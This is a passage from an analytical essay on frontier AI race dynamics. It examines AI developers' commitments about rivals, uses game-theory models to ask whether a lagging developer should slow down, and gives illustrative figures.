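In the original case, if Anthropic justified continuing mainly by arguing that its systems add little to the danger others already create, it would have to compare its capabilities and precautions with its competitors' in a published Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, would then have to approve the report explicitly. Without that argument, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough.

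Even if Anthropic itself were three months ahead, it would probably have no duty to delay. A rival only three months behind is likely to build a similar model soon, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it wouldn't. The public gap in September 2026 was even shorter, at one to two months.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

If every developer adopted Anthropic's lead commitment but none could tell that it was ahead, none would be required to delay, even if one had a long lead. Public rankings would not solve this, because developers hold models back for different lengths of time, so the developer with the best public model may not have the best internal one.

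Uncertainty about the size of its lead can make a developer wait longer before restraining itself. Suppose a lead counts as significant at two months, and the leader's estimate of its lead has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two months. To keep the chance of restraining itself when its lead is under two months to at most 5%, the leader has to wait for an estimate of at least 5.3 months (2 + 1.645 × 2).

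| True lead | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the leader restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 13% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 64% |
| 3 months | Half a month | 64% |

These figures are invented, but cutting the error to half a month has the same effect as doubling the lead. Embedded evaluators who reported on capabilities could therefore make a lead commitment much more effective. Embedded evaluators now mostly study whether models misbehave.

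OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has changed the risks before it relaxes its safeguards, so it keeps them when it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, so it can continue when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic could reverse this by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close, but it would then sometimes delay when it was actually behind.

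One careless developer can weaken several of these rules at once. If it releases a high-risk system with poor safeguards, OpenAI may be free to relax its own. If that system is also highly capable, Anthropic no longer has to match the precautions of the careful competitors.

In principle, the Charter and Anthropic's lead commitment could reinforce each other. If followers stopped competing with a careful leader, the leader would have clear evidence that nobody was close behind, and would then have to use its lead for safety. But a single serious competitor that refused to stop would end that duty.

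Anthropic's commitment also resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the leader holds back while its rival catches up. In their model, the rival then slows down too. Anthropic's duty to delay ends once its lead is no longer significant, and a new duty to match competitors begins only if all those with highly capable models are careful.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses

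No developer is known to have invoked any of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment to its safeguards, so the lack of an announcement is good evidence that it has not adjusted them, unless it has broken its rule. The provisions described above do not require Google DeepMind or Meta to make such an announcement, so they could take a rival's conduct into account without outsiders knowing.

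Developers gave other reasons for the slowdowns of 2026, and OpenAI's concerned its own systems. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called proactive and not a response to a security incident, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

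Anthropic's delay comes closest to the lead commitment in practice, because Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of Google's best model on a public index that month. But Anthropic is not known to have declared any model highly capable or claimed a significant lead, and its policy already allowed it to pause without doing either.

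## Whether a developer that is behind should slow down

The rules that developers have written for themselves ask almost nothing of a company merely because a rival is ahead. The case that such a company should slow down anyway depends on what slowing down would achieve, and it needs five premises:

1. The follower is unlikely to overtake the leader.
2. Its pursuit makes a disaster more likely.
3. If it stopped, the leader would use the relief for safety.
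4. The follower can accept a safe victory by the leader.
5. Nobody else would take the follower's place.

If all five conditions hold, a developer that is behind gives up a small chance of winning by slowing down, in return for better odds of a future it finds acceptable.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a follower has a 15% chance of winning if it races. The chance of disaster is 30% if it races and 20% if it yields (stops competing for first place). Count a disaster as 0, the follower's own safe win as 1 and the rival's safe win as v. (In the 2013 race model, v is 1 minus enmity.) Racing is worth 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.85v) to the follower, and yielding is worth 0.8v. The follower should yield if v is above about 0.51.

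The threshold is close to one half because the probabilities favoring each choice are almost equal. Yielding raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 10 percentage points, each worth v. Racing gives the follower a 10.5% chance (0.7 × 0.15) of winning safely in the rival's place, which is worth 1 − v. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold as follows.

| Change to the example | The follower should yield if v is above |
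|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| It has a 5% chance of winning | 0.26 |
| It has a 30% chance of winning | 0.68 |
| The risk falls to 10% if it yields | 0.34 |
| The risk falls only to 25% if it yields | 0.68 |
| The risk stays at 30% if it yields | 1, so it never gains by yielding |

A poor chance of winning is not enough reason for a developer to slow down. If slowing down would not reduce the risk, even a developer with a 1% chance of winning does better to keep racing.

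The follower's interest can also differ from everyone else's. For people who don't mind which company wins, v is 1, and yielding raises the value of the outcome from 0.70 to 0.80. A follower with a v of 0.3 gets 0.28 from racing and 0.24 from yielding, so it will race, adding ten percentage points to the public's risk for a small chance of winning.

### How likely the follower is to overtake

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year behind two rivals that are level with each other therefore has about a 17% chance of winning. A company two months behind has a 30% chance, compared with 33% if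 all three were level.

Gan derived the benefit of a head start from an assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into research, not from measurements. But the frequent changes of leader on Epoch AI's index also suggest that a company one or two months behind has a real chance of winning. In a race between two companies, Gan's formula puts that chance at 46%, in which case the company in the example should yield only if v is above 0.76. The first premise therefore fails for the closest follower, though it may hold for a company a year behind.

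Distance has a less obvious effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that each either pause or race. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The appendix has formulas for how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before pausing is the better choice. The figures below are for a winner-takes-all race in which luck matters little.

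| Gap | Leader pauses if the follower pauses | Leader pauses if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader pauses | Follower pauses if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | At any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. At a gap of 0.2, a follower facing a leader that has paused would win 12% of the time by pausing too, and 38% of the time by racing. Most of its wins would come from racing, so it has few safe wins to lose by taking risks. If a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The paper calls this situation Subversion.

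This result differs from the example, where a worse chance of winning makes yielding more attractive, because the two-state model assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe and that each state takes the other's choice as given. In the model, a follower that will probably lose therefore adds little danger by trying, whereas in the example the attempt adds ten points of risk even when it fails.

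### How the pursuit could add danger

A developer that is behind can raise the risk through its own systems, which may escape during tests, be stolen or help people who want to do harm. It can also raise the risk by putting pressure on the leader, which has less time for safety work when a rival is close behind.

A company that is behind can reduce the danger from its own systems by slowing down, without anyone's help and without telling anyone. Slowing down relieves the pressure on the leader only if the leader notices and responds. A company that slows its research quietly and still looks like a threat therefore gets only the first benefit.

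Under a strict version of frontier hazard, the only remaining consideration would be the pressure on the leader, but the attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on that version.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that shared danger doesn't give competing developers a reason for restraint. In his model, whoever first deploys AGI pays a cost I and gains a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both sides lose D. When the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so each side prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

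Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being safe (π = 0.7), costs its developer 10 to deploy (I), and earns the first to deploy a prize of 50 (V) if it is safe, but does 100 in damage to each side (D) if it is not. Deploying first is then worth −5, compared with 0 if nobody deploys and −30 if the rival deploys first. Both sides therefore race, even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With the other figures unchanged, it runs from about 14 to 57. A worse disaster widens the range because only the upper limit depends on D.

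The disaster term cancels only because π has the same value in Tan's basic model whoever deploys, which assumes that the follower's pursuit adds no danger. Suppose instead that V is 20 and that the follower would have to cut corners to arrive first, so its system would be safe with probability 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the leader's. Deploying first is then worth −38 to the follower, and letting the leader go first is worth −30. The follower should therefore let the leader go first, and a worse disaster would strengthen the case for doing so.

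In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

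A firm that would suffer from a catastrophe whether it stayed in the race or left can still make the catastrophe less likely by leaving. In the same model, each extra firm shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed, so having one fewer firm would lower the risk. The fact that a firm would suffer either way explains why it might stay in a race it regrets, but doesn't justify endangering other people.

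Gan estimates how much each source adds to the pressure to race, measured by how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time, expressed in percent. The three companies deciding together would accept another month if it removed at least 0.25%, while a company deciding alone would require 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from preferring income sooner and 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger the company's own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, because arriving earlier takes the prize from someone else.

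Those proportions follow largely from Gan's assumption about how fast the companies race. The contest also matters less when the risk is lower. Gan calculates how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule would disappear without the contest. The share depends on whether the contest or the uncounted danger is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, it is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. If this is roughly right, telling a follower more about the danger will change its behaviour less than making second place worth more.

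### What the leader would do with the relief

A leader with no close rival can wait longer before deploying. In Tan's model, reliable proof that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time lets the leader take proper account of the possible disaster. With the figures above, it would then wait until the prize reached 57 instead of 14. If the two sides decided jointly, they would wait until the prize reached 100, because they would count both sides' losses, while the leader counts only its own.

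The leader has promised the follower nothing, so it may also use the relief to make more profit or extend its lead. Gan's results suggest that rivals would slow down only partly in response. If one of the three companies cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 6%.

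A smaller slowdown could even lead competitors to speed up. If two companies start level and one slows slightly, the other always slows too. With three companies, the others slow only if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and with four, only if it is more than eight times that value. Below those thresholds, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. According to UChicago Harris, they think competitors should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too.

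In Gan's model, a selfish company would not yield even for the large drop from 75% to 57%. By the formula from the earlier example, a company with a one-in-three chance of winning should yield only if the rival's win is worth at least 0.32 to it, before counting any loss from later arrival. Gan assumes that a company that misses the prize keeps only a quarter of what the winner has, which is below that threshold. The company would therefore lose by making a cut that would plainly benefit the public.

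A follower can protect itself by slowing down in steps and asking the leader for something in return at each one. An embedded evaluator could check whether the leader had put more of its computing power into safety or postponed a training run, and the follower could resume if it hadn't. This requires some contact between the two, or a third party that both trust. It also gets harder near the end of the race, because, as Tan warns, a follower that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything.

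### The claim to be in safer hands

The most common reason for rejecting the fourth premise is that the leader is less careful. TIME's essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) describes the worry that if the safer laboratory or country pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future.

Tan attributes versions of the claim to three company heads, but these differ more than he acknowledges. According to Tan, Amodei says Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a correction to what he saw as misaligned systems at OpenAI and Google. Altman has described AGI led by a democratic United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Only Musk's version is mainly a claim to build a safer system than a competitor, since Amodei's is about influence and Altman's is about governments.

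In Tan's model, the belief adds D × (own π − rival's π) to the value of going first. He calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 100 and a company thinks its system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment in the figures used above. The company would then go first for a prize of any size. Because D multiplies the difference, people who trust themselves more than their rivals have more reason to hurry the more they fear a catastrophe.

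A follower's belief that its own system would be safer should count for more when it has a better chance of winning. Suppose the follower in the original example thinks its own system has a 0.9 probability of being safe, and the leader's has a 0.7 probability under pressure and 0.8 without it. If the follower has a 15% chance of winning, the threshold for yielding rises from 0.51 to 0.66. If it has a 45% chance, the threshold rises from 0.76 to 0.98, so it should almost never yield. The belief is therefore a serious reason for a close second to keep racing, but a weak one for a company far behind, which would mostly be adding pressure to a leader it already considers careless.

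A company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals is also suspect, because it judges its own care from the inside and theirs from their accidents and press releases. If several companies each decide independently whether they are careful enough to go ahead, the most overconfident one is the most likely to do so. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom and others named in 2016. The essay in TIME compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that he can at least run more carefully than Bob.

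A developer that justifies catching up by being more careful than the leader may also lose that care in the process. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so developers who abandon safety may get there first. That is a good reason to fear a reckless leader, but also a reason to doubt that a careful company could overtake one and remain careful.

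Amodei's argument about influence does not justify trying to overtake the leader, since he accepts that a company can have influence without leading. If Anthropic or any other company relies on this argument, it should be willing to let a rival keep first place.

A follower may dislike the leader's win and still prefer it to a race. Relative to a world in which nobody builds the technology, the follower might value its own win at 1, the rival's win at −1 and a disaster at −9. On the example's scale, where a disaster is 0 and an own win is 1, the rival's win is then worth (−1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.8. The follower should therefore yield, even though it considers the rival's win a serious harm. Racing at the original odds would be justified only if the rival's win were about half as bad as the disaster, and someone who takes "disaster" to mean human extinction will rarely think another AI company's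 win is that bad.

There are also options between racing and giving up. In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that rivals could decide at random who drops out. In the example, a draw that gave the follower a 15% chance of continuing would be worth 0.8 × (0.15 + 0.85v) to the follower, more than racing at any value of v. The leader would gain too, but it would have to stop if it lost the draw, and it is hard to imagine a trillion-dollar company doing so. Giving the loser a share of the winner's profits would be easier to enforce. In Tan's model, if second place brings 30% of the prize, the point at which both sides rush to deploy rises from 14 to 36.

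### Third companies and China

If another company takes the follower's place, yielding leaves the risk at 30%. If there is a 50% chance of this happening, the expected risk after yielding is 25%, and the threshold for v rises to 0.68. Replacement is plausible because when a company steps back, its researchers, customers and investors will look for somewhere else to go.

A replacement may start from further behind, however, and need time to catch up. The pressure on a leader comes mainly from its nearest rival. If the second company is two months behind and the third is five, the leader's margin grows by three months when the second yields, until the third closes the gap. The third company's withdrawal would do little to ease the pressure on the leader, because the second would still be there. The third company's best reason for slowing down is the danger from its own systems.

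People often cite China as a reason not to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute responded to a call for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop it with over $53 billion in investment. The institute argued that a pause by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a side that fell months behind could stay behind permanently, and that each side would be too tempted to break a treaty.

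This is an argument against a slowdown by the leader, or by every American company at once, but only a weak one against a slowdown by the company in second place. If OpenAI or Anthropic yielded to the other, the American lead of about seven months over China would not immediately change. It might shrink later if domestic competition had been making the leader move faster, but an American leader that slowed somewhat would still be months ahead.

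For countries, the two-state model gives the objection some support. If the leader pauses, a follower at a gap of 0.2 keeps racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. That figure falls to 2.2 if losing is only 70% as bad, so promising the loser part of the benefits would make a follower more willing to stop. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's, and that deterrence and cooperation can change whether an opponent races. But governments may not weigh the risks this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

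### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Many arguments for racing assume that it is the best choice whatever the rival does. A philosophy teacher disputes this in the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In his model, two equally strong sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W, but the winner may lose control of its system, which is a disaster for both sides. If neither builds, nothing changes. The table uses his definitions and sets the value of the disaster at −9W.

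| Chance that the winner loses control | Neither builds | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it becomes a stag hunt: building alone is worse than holding back together, so neither side has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. The threshold between the two games is W ÷ (W + loss from disaster), which is 10% here. It would be 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it were only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable.

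The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that building AGI amounts to firing a weapon, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that how bad it is to lose doesn't change the level of risk at which the game changes. That is correct, but how bad it is to lose does affect how much trust an agreement needs. At a 20% risk, a side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, it would have to be 71% sure. If losing is as bad as Ash fears, an agreement is harder to reach, but it would still hold once both sides trusted it.

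These results give a follower no reason to yield to a leader that is certain to race, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in both rows of the table. But in the model, the chance of disaster is the same whether one side builds or both do. If a second builder raised that chance from 20% to 30%, as in the follower's example, both building would be worth −2.70 and holding back alone −2.60. Each side would then do better to hold back whatever the other did. The post's author similarly notes in a comment that if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster, pausing becomes the only equilibrium at high levels of risk.

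### Spending more on safety without slowing down

A company can increase its safety investment without slowing its capability research, for example by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In Gan's model, racing companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If every company raised the safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would choose to race faster. The White House accord of September 2026 similarly sets up controls and audits but does not limit speed, and Gan expects it to reduce risk without slowing the race.

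The argument for this kind of spending depends on far fewer assumptions than the argument for yielding. The follower only has to believe that its own systems are dangerous and that the money would make them less so. It doesn't have to trust the leader, accept the leader's victory or worry about who would replace it. For example, the follower with a v of 0.3 gains by racing. If it could cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 27% by securing its own systems better, and this lowered its chance of winning from 15% to 14%, racing would be worth 0.291 to it instead of 0.284. It could give up about 2.4 points of its chance of winning before the precaution left it worse off.

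A follower that is short of money may be unable to afford this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms compete. With few firms, it may improve safety. If that is right, a well-funded follower could be less dangerous than a struggling one.

Safety research can also do more good when the leader uses it than when the follower does. If only the winner's system matters and the follower has a 15% chance of winning, making the follower's system ten percentage points safer lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points. Giving the leader a method that makes its system ten points safer lowers the risk by 8.5 points. Ord's paper lists an agreement to publish safety research as one alternative to an all-out race. The leader might respond to safer methods by going faster, which would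 cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's model, racing companies do speed up when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only a quarter to a third of the gain.
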